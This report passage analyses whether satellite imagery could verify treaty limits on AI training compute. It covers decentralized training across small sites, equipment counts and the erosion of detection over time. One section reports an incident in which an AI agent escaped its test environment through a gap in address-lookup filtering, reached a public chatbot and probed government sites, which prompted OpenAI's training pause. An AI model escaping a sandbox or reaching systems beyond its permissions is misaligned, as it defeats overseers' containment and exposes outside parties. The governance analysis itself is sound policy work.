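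The targets of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 match the draft treaty's ban, the EU threshold and the California threshold, respectively. Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed all three without using any site large enough for the proposed register.

In the last two columns, cost rises by a factor of about 2,400 from the first row to the last, while quality-adjusted compute rises by a factor of only 16. A developer who spent $3.8 billion would get a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4 in 2023. The 4,706 sites would contain about 75,000 H100s. In one building at 35% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 22 days, instead of up to two years across the separate sites.

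Quality-adjusted compute may undervalue the smaller runs. Developers often train a model on more text than the ideal balance suggests, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. Rahman makes this point about modest overtraining, but it would hardly justify the run in the last row, which uses about 51 times as much text as the ideal balance suggests.

Some rows of the table are more reliable than others. The formulas for the losses come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. Rahman extrapolates them by 10 to 300 times in model size and by up to 250 times in the number of copies. The first row needs little extrapolation, because it uses two sites and about twice the computing of a completed run. The second row is plausible. The last row is a rough guess, because it uses about 200 times as much computing as Covenant-72B and splits each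 copy between two sites. More cautious assumptions about that splitting would roughly halve the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites.

Slower connections also make this training much more expensive. The hardware to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost about $13 million at 1 gigabit a second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits a second. Rahman rejects limiting internet speeds to raise the cost, because the limit would have to cover ordinary households and businesses and would impose an extreme burden on people who have nothing to do with AI.

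### What a 20-kilowatt site looks like

By Scher and Thiergart's ratio of power to chips, a site with 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes. The chips fit into a rack or two, and ordinary air conditioning can remove the heat, so the building would look like a shop or an office even in a sharp thermal image.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that about 2.5 million American commercial buildings have cooling equipment of this kind. If 34 of them contained the sites in the table's second row, the chance that a given building was part of the run would be about 1 in 75,000. If a sensor were 18 times as likely to flag a building with a site as one without, as in the earlier false-alarm example, a flagged building would still have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being part of the run. No such sensor exists for sites this small, and an operator would not have to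 use commercial buildings.

The largest simulated run draws about 94 MW in total, which would be conspicuous at one site but would not stand out from a country's normal electricity demand if divided among 4,706 sites. A satellite search would therefore miss a run of this kind at every scale in the table.

### A few large sites joined by fibre

Companies, by contrast, spread out training because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. These sites are large, and fast private cables can connect them, so developers can keep using ordinary data parallelism.

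Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 data centres in the eastern United States. Each data centre sits beside an existing gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a ring of 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable connects them. In 100 days they could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times more than the largest training run at the time of the estimate.

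The sites would have to exchange gradients after every batch, but at this scale each batch is so large that it takes nearly five seconds to process. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of cable. Most of the quarter-second is needed to send 16 bits for each of the model's 72 trillion weights, which takes about 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second. That is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the cable and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what it would cost to build the data centres. The exchanges would lengthen the run by at most five days.

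All 23 sites would be visible. Even the smallest has 30 times the capacity of the roughly 10 MW site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider the smallest detectable, and each would need its own cooling plant, substation and construction workforce. Analysts could estimate the total capacity much as they do for a single campus. They could not see from orbit which sites were working together, because the cables run underground and a new trench looks like any other telecoms work. A limit on the size of each data centre would therefore do little to restrict the size of a training run. A limit on a state's total capacity would still cover this arrangement, though checking compliance would be subject to errors in estimating each site's capacity.

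### Sites just below the detection floor

Rahman's sites are much smaller than they need to be to escape satellites, because the study is about a rule on registering clusters. Epoch AI's sites are much larger. A verifier with only satellites would have more trouble with sites of a few megawatts.

A single such site is enough to reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the run should take about three months. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and will total about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP (*斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*, 2026). Eleven racks draw a little over 1 MW. Outside observers know about the run only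 because Marin publishes its plans and progress online.

A state that wanted to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run quickly would need more than one site of this size. The table compares three ways of arranging a similar number of chips. The middle row applies the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI cites for eight groups, and the costs use Rahman's prices for chips, servers and networking.

| Arrangement | H100e | Hardware cost | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Visible to satellites? |
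|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site of 80 MW | 80,000 | $4.0 billion | 21 days | Yes, unless underground or disguised |
| Eight sites of 10 MW | 80,000 | $4.0 billion | About 31 days | At the edge of detection |
| 4,706 sites of 20 kilowatts | 75,000 | $3.8 billion | Up to two years | No |

Dividing the chips among eight sites would add about ten days to the run and let the state avoid building anything that analysts could easily recognise. Each site would have room for a full-sized model, so the run would largely avoid the overtraining that hampers very small sites. This estimate is also an extrapolation, since the published comparisons of eight groups stop at models of about 10 billion weights. But it involves almost no extrapolation in the number of sites, and a state seems more likely to choose eight sites than thousands of tiny ones.

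A verifier who found one of the eight sites would learn less than one who found an 80 MW campus, because 10,000 H100e alone would take about 167 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The verifier would have to connect the site to the others. Rahman raises the same difficulty for smaller sites, where even an inspector inside the building might not be able to prove that its chips were part of a larger run.

### Cost, data and time

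The usual objection to these scenarios is that spreading training out is expensive. At 10^25 FLOP, Rahman estimates that it costs about three times as much as training on a single cluster. That would discourage a company, which has to compete on cost, but $31 million is very little for a government. The objection is stronger at 10^26 FLOP, where spreading the chips out would produce a much worse model than using them in a single cluster.

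Data may be a tighter limit. The largest simulated run would need tens of trillions of tokens of unique text, which Rahman says is more than anyone has collected from the open web. Marin plans to use about 18 trillion. A developer without enough text would have to repeat it, and the model would improve less than the table suggests.

The time allowed also matters. At today's pace of progress, with a limit of four and a half months, the two sites in the table's first row would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 would take at least 11 sites, which would still be cheap. Rahman argues that shorter runs would reduce the quality of the model without making evasion infeasible. This seems right for the lower thresholds but doubtful for 10^26, where a developer with six months would need at least four times as many sites, or nearly 19,000.

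Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement in the method, so a secret project would usually remain behind them. But they would lose that advantage under an agreement that stopped them from training.

### Registries, informants and inspections

Spreading a training run over many small sites makes it harder to see, but it also raises the risk that someone will report it, because people have to buy, install and repair the chips at every site. If each site had a 1% chance of exposure per year, the chance that at least one would be exposed within two years would be 4% for two sites and about 50% for 34 sites. With 4,706 sites, exposure would be practically certain.

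Each of the eight larger sites would employ more people, so suppose the chance is 10% a year. The total risk during a month-long run would be only about 7%, but it would be over 80% if the sites also took two years to build and equip. A state that used existing buildings and a small, trusted staff would face a much lower risk. The real percentages are unknown.

Rahman rates several measures by how well they would work against states and against everyone else:

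| Measure | Against companies and other groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry that checks locations | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for informants | High | Low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

None rates "high" against a state, and all of them need rules, people or equipment on the ground. The memory limit would extend the draft treaty's register to any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can currently hold a large model and stay below a limit based only on computing power. Rahman estimates that closing this gap would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. The extra sites would need more staff, which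 would also make informants more useful.

Training with methods like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing a site, and inspections have to account for this. Rahman suggests coordinating inspections of all the suspected sites, because visiting them one at a time would warn the others and let the run continue.

A registry would record where all the chips are, rather than looking for the sites that use them. It would work against every arrangement in this section, because each 10^26 FLOP run needs around 80,000 H100e, however the state divides them. But a registry depends on tracking chips from the factory, so it would be weak against chips that a state had already bought or smuggled. Chips that could prove their location would help, but current chips lack this ability, and Rahman notes that owners could add it only to those with suitable firmware.

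*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip meters that count FLOP would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Until chips with these meters make up most of the stock, a state could train on older chips, and Decoupled DiLoCo allows it to combine several generations in one run.

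## Which restrictions outside observation alone could support

Outside observation could support some restrictions on buildings and heavy equipment, but none on what chips compute. The Federation of American Scientists describes a disagreement among researchers about how useful satellite images are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they show little about how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they draw. The Federation answers that images can still be used to check visible infrastructure and construction progress. Heim and Pilz's doubts rule out relying on images to verify a rule about training runs, but they matter much less for a rule about new buildings.

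The table assesses whether outside observation alone could support each of eight restrictions, using the five questions about visible marks, measurement error, lawful look-alikes, warning time and the detection floor. The entries are rough estimates that assume ordinary surface sites and good commercial images.

| Restriction | Smallest violation likely to be seen | Main lawful look-alike | Time to detection | Can outside observation support it? |
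|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new sites above 100 MW | A new site of about 100 MW | Warehouse or factory under construction | Months, usually before the site runs | Yes |
| Cap on power per site | About 2.4 times the cap | Spare cooling equipment | Months, as equipment goes in | Yes, with a wide margin |
| Shutdown of named sites | Near-full load for about two weeks, or any rebuilding of dismantled cooling | Ventilation and maintenance | About two weeks, or before the restart if the cooling is gone | Yes if the owner dismantles the cooling, otherwise only in part |
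| Ban on power plants or substations for data centres | A new plant or substation beside a known data centre | Ordinary grid expansion | Months | Only beside known sites |
| National cap on total capacity | Two to three times the cap | Ordinary data centres | A year or more | No, except for a gross breach |
| Registration of clusters above 16 H100e | About 10,000 H100e | Shops, offices and factories | Probably never | No |
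| Cap on FLOP per run | None | Inference and smaller training runs | Never from images alone | No |
| Inference allowed, training banned | None | Inference | Never from images alone | No |

### A freeze on very large new sites

An agreement that bans new data centres above 100 MW should cover all of them, whether or not they run AI, so that analysts would not have to tell the two kinds apart. They would still have to distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories.

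The cooling and power equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse appears late in construction. The Federation lists it seventh of eight stages that an analyst can follow, after site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding, and before commissioning. At Ajman, builders broke ground in October 2024 and were still working on the roof thirteen months later. An analyst without other information might have suspected a data centre within months but could not have been confident for more than a year.

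There would usually be time to respond. The Federation puts the normal time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, although some of that is planning on paper. The exception is a site like the first Colossus cluster, which xAI reportedly built in 122 days inside a disused factory. An annual survey of the whole country would have a one in three chance of falling within those 122 days. At least one monthly survey would always fall within them, and free Sentinel-2 images could show analysts where to buy sharper ones.

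A state could stay below the limit by building four 90 MW sites instead of one 360 MW site. It could also put newer chips into existing buildings, which a freeze on construction allows. The freeze would therefore restrict growth in power and floor space, but not the growth in computing that comes from newer chips.

### A cap on power per site, and the turbines at Colossus

A cap on each site's power would need a wide margin, since analysts could reliably detect a violation only when a site used at least about 2.4 times the limit. Under a 100 MW cap, a site could reach about 240 MW before detection was nearly certain. At Omaha's ratio of 840 H100 equivalents per megawatt, the extra 140 MW could power about 118,000 H100 equivalents.

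Counting equipment is much more precise than estimating power. In the spring of 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus showed 35 gas turbines, while the permits on offer covered 15. Turbines are easy to count from above because, according to the Federation, their exhaust stacks look like circles, their air filters look like grey squares, and operators set them in neat rows facing the same way. Estimates of the same site's power from its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

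Treaty drafters could write limits in units that an analyst can count, such as the number of turbines, chillers or transformers at a named site. They would also have to require owners to keep the equipment outdoors and uncovered, so that putting a roof over the turbines would be a violation regardless of how many were underneath.

Colossus was an easy case in other respects. xAI did not hide the turbines, the permits were public, and campaigners could fly over the site, whereas a foreign state would have to rely on satellites. The limit also did little to restrict computing. As xAI removed turbines, the local utility was preparing to double the site's grid supply to 300 MW, so xAI could probably comply without running fewer chips.

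A cap per site also needs a definition of a site. Without one, a developer could build three 90 MW data centres next to one another and join them with fibre. Negotiators could set a minimum distance between sites, which analysts could measure easily, but developers can now train one model across much greater distances.

### Power plants and substations

A ban on power plants or substations for data centres is hard to check because it depends on what the equipment is for. An image can show a new substation but rarely its customers. The Federation warns that a substation beside a data hall may serve unrelated facilities, and that a data centre may draw its power from a plant far away. If a country built 300 large substations in a year and three of them supplied undeclared data centres, an analyst who found all 300 but couldn't tell them apart would have only a 1% chance of being right that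 any given one supplied an undeclared data centre.

A developer also may not need new power equipment. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW training run used 23 existing gas power stations with spare capacity. Temporary turbines can arrive quickly, as they did at Colossus.

The ban can therefore be enforced only beside data centres that analysts already know, where it adds little to a cap on power per site. Images of new power lines and substations are more useful as leads. A large new connection to a supposed warehouse, for example, is a good reason to buy a sharper image.

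### A shutdown of named sites

A shutdown is easier to check than a freeze in one respect, because the agreement names the sites and nobody has to search for them. Turbine exhaust or fans spinning across a whole building would reveal a site running near full load. If a suitable satellite passed every eight days and clouds spoiled half its images, the first clear image would come an average of about 12 days after a restart. A site of 100,000 H100e could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

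The main weakness is that a large site could run a tenth of its chips unnoticed. An agreement could close this gap by requiring owners to remove chillers, cooling towers and transformers, because analysts would probably see owners reinstalling the equipment before the chips ran.

Seeing that the cooling has been dismantled does not establish where the chips are, however. By Rahman's figures, an Nvidia rack with 72 GB200 chips has the computing power of about 164 H100s at 16-bit precision. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 600 such racks, which a few dozen lorries could carry away. Satellites could confirm that the building had closed but would be unlikely to track the lorries.

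### National totals and small clusters

To verify a national cap on total capacity, analysts would have to add up their estimates for every site. Some of their errors would cancel out. If they estimated 25 sites of equal size, each to within a factor of two and with independent errors, the total would be accurate to about 15%. Errors about chips would not cancel, because analysts who misjudged what a country's companies had bought would misjudge most of its sites in the same direction.

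The sites that analysts have not found are a larger problem. Epoch AI is unsure how much its data covers, and that alone means the world total could be anywhere from 20 to 52 million H100e. For China, including chips rented abroad, IAPS's figures imply about 1.8 million H100e and ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million. Under a cap of 2 million, China would be complying by the first figure and 40% over by the second. A cap in megawatts would remove the uncertainty about chips but not about missing sites. Outside observation could therefore reveal only a very large breach, probably after a year or more of construction.

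Outside observation much more clearly fails to support registration of clusters above 16 H100e, because the smallest site that analysts are likely to recognise is some 600 times that size. Intercepting internet traffic would not help much either. Rahman calculates that sites of 16 H100e could together exceed 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second of traffic each, which is below the average American household's upload speed of 57 megabits a second.

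The alternative is to use the chips themselves to verify their location. In a method Rahman discusses, a server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Rahman adds that many chips failing to respond at once would also be a warning. The method would work for clusters of any size, but manufacturers would have to build it into the chips and owners would have to leave it switched on.

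### A 50 MW site and a cap on training runs

A cap on FLOP per run fails even when analysts know about every site. Consider a data centre with 50 MW of IT power, about the smallest that the Federation's study covers. With chips as efficient as those at Google's Omaha site, its computing over 90 days would be:

50 MW × 840 H100e per MW = 42,000 H100e

42,000 H100e × 6 × 10^19 FLOP a day × 90 days ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP

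This is more than twice the threshold in California's law, which the site would reach in about 40 days. The result depends little on which chips the site uses.

| Chips as efficient as those at | H100e at 50 MW | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 24,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 70 days |
| Google Omaha | 42,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 40 days |
| Google Lincoln | 70,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 24 days |
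| Microsoft Narvik (planned) | 145,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 12 days |

The calculation assumes that the chips reach 35% of their peak speed. If the Omaha chips reached only 20%, the site would still perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A site with those chips would have to be smaller than about 22 MW to stay under 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Even then, it could pass the threshold by running longer or working with other sites.

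Finding the 50 MW site would reveal little about whether anyone had broken a FLOP cap. The building is lawful under the cap, and it would look the same if its chips spent the 90 days answering customers' questions. An analyst could at best report that the site was big enough to exceed the cap, which is also true of most large data centres with AI chips.

Inspectors could do much better. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator records what its chips did and a verifier checks the record, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. The 50 MW site would have about 91 million H100e-hours in 90 days, and a 10^26 FLOP run at 35% of peak speed would need about 40 million. The operator would therefore have to account for at least 56% of the site's hours, or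 about 85% if the verifier assumed the chips could run at full speed. The verifier could also use satellite images to check roughly whether the cooling equipment matched the declared number of chips.

### OpenAI's pause as a test case

In autumn 2026, OpenAI voluntarily did what a ban on training that still allowed inference would require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's halt to training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The halt came after an AI agent escaped the limits of its test environment. The agent used a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to reach a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报). The pause also covered the newest models' use of software tools, but ChatGPT and the services that OpenAI sells to developers kept running.

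Outsiders probably could not have confirmed the pause from images. OpenAI's services still needed a great deal of computing, and nobody outside knows exactly how the company divides its chips between customers and research. It also had a commercial reason to use the idle chips to serve customers, and the chips would then have drawn about as much power as before. The pause lasted only 11 days. In that time, a satellite that passed every eight days and lost half its images to cloud would have had about a 59% chance of getting at least one clear view of a given site.

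Images might have shown signs that training had stopped if OpenAI had reserved a whole building for it and left the chips idle. The building's power use would have fallen to perhaps a quarter of normal, and a sharp thermal image taken at midnight might have shown cooler chillers. But an analyst would have needed to know what the building was for and how it looked at full load. One cool building would also have been weak evidence that the company had stopped training everywhere else. A developer that secretly kept 100,000 H100e training for those 11 days could have performed about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds of California's threshold.

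The public relied on the company's own statements, which came late. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival state that had agreed to pause at the same time would have wanted to know within days.

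An earlier pause would have been even harder to check. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller training runs continued. To confirm this, an outside observer would have had to distinguish a large training run from several small ones in the same buildings, as they would to verify a FLOP cap.

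None of this suggests that the company broke its promise. A pause is easier to trust when people with access can examine it, and some outsiders had access to OpenAI's systems that autumn. KSL reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found new vulnerabilities in an internal system. They were looking for security flaws, but a similar arrangement could let inspectors check a pause.

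### How better chips and algorithms erode the verdicts

The verdicts depend on how much power a dangerous training run needs, which is falling. At present, a site of about 22 MW could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. If better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for the same capability by a factor of three each year, and chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, the power needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would fall by a factor of 4.8 each year.

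Progress would probably be slower under an agreement that restricted research. Rahman's rates for that case are 50% a year for software and 6% a year for hardware. If the 6% also applied to computing per watt, the site would shrink by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

| Years from now | Site needed at recent rates | Site needed at Rahman's slower rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 MW | 22 MW |
| 1 | 4.6 MW | 14 MW |
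| 2 | 1.0 MW | 8.7 MW |
| 3 | 0.2 MW | 5.5 MW |

The site would fall below the detection floor of about 10 MW in roughly six months at recent rates and in less than two years at the slower rates. The table is for a fixed level of capability. A state that wanted to match the newest models elsewhere would need far more computing power and would be easier to notice.

The analyst's task would stay the same under a freeze on new sites or a cap on power per site, but the rule would restrict less each year. Negotiators could lower the cap to compensate. A 100 MW cap that fell fast enough to keep the useful computing at each site constant would reach 10 MW in about a year and a half at recent rates, or five years at the slower ones. After that, satellites could no longer reliably find violations. By then, the cap would also have forced the owners of many existing sites to remove equipment.

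A shutdown would be more durable if owners had dismantled the cooling, because new chips would still need it. Where the cooling remained, the few chips an owner could secretly run would provide more computing with each generation. A ban on new power plants would limit developers less over time, since they could increase their computing without more electricity. A national cap in megawatts would allow more computing every year, while a cap in H100 equivalents would become harder to check as the chips in use became more varied.

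More efficient chips would reduce the power that small clusters draw. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Narvik, 16 H100e would draw about 5.5 kilowatts, as much as two electric kettles. Outside observation already can't support a cap on FLOP or a ban on training, and better chips would let more sites break either rule.

Low-communication training has a similar effect because it lets several small sites do the work of a larger one. For planning purposes, Harack and colleagues assume that states will be able to spread training over many places with little loss and that algorithms may improve quickly. They conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. An agreement that relied on satellites could ignore these possibilities only for a short time.

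### Whether a weak but checkable limit is worth having

The case for a partial limit is that it would slow a race and give warning. If no one could add large sites, growth in computing would have to come from better chips or new uses of existing sites. The largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If power were fixed and chips improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, those runs would grow about fourfold in three years, instead of 125-fold. Developers could reduce the slowdown by training for longer, joining sites together or taking chips away from customers, but it would still be large. Better algorithms would add to progress with or without the limit.

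Early warning could be useful even without a slowdown. Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" but argues that it can make surprise less damaging while both sides keep developing AI. His bargain includes declarations and records of chip use, so it would reveal much more than satellites do. A freeze would give a cruder warning. If a rival saw ground broken on a 1 GW site, it would know that the other side was abandoning the agreement, probably a year or more before the site ran.

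Daley also notes that this appeals only to states that expect any lead to be temporary. A state that thought a large lead would be permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring that helped its rival respond.

Critics of partial limits expect them to push work out of sight. Scher and Thiergart point out that large training runs would probably take place in a few big data centres if nobody restricted them. A ban would make violations covert, perhaps spread across many sites. Verifiers could then lose sight of the largest projects, which are now easy to find and sometimes publicly announced. The superpowers similarly moved their nuclear tests underground after 1963.

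This objection is stronger against a ban on training than against a freeze. A state under a ban has to hide any training it wants to continue, while one under a freeze can still train openly in its existing buildings. It would have a reason to hide a new site only if it needed more power than those buildings could supply. But a freeze is also a weak limit, because it leaves existing chips running and so cannot prevent another large training run. If the world has about 34 million H100e, those chips could together perform 10^26 FLOP in little more than an hour.

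Another criticism is that a visible limit gives false assurance. A government might see no new construction and conclude that its rival had stopped developing stronger models, when the rival had changed its chips and continued. Baker and colleagues stress that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. An agreement that looked stronger than it was could put a state at that disadvantage without its knowledge.

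Blunt rules also burden lawful users. Baker and colleagues give the example of American export controls, which block harmless uses of advanced chips along with military ones because the seller cannot verify how buyers use them. A freeze on all large data centres would likewise stop those that run ordinary websites or medical research.

A freeze on very large sites still seems worth having if the alternative is no limit and governments use it to slow construction and get early warning. It would be a poor substitute for a ban on training, because satellites cannot show whether a rival is obeying such a ban. The case for a freeze weakens as chips improve, so an agreement would need a fixed date, perhaps two years after it took effect, by which states either accepted inspectors or reconsidered the deal. Daley recommends that the parties define a significant breach and its consequences in advance.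 For a freeze, they could define the breach as installing cooling or power equipment for more than a stated number of megawatts at a new site, which analysts could check against images before any chips arrived.
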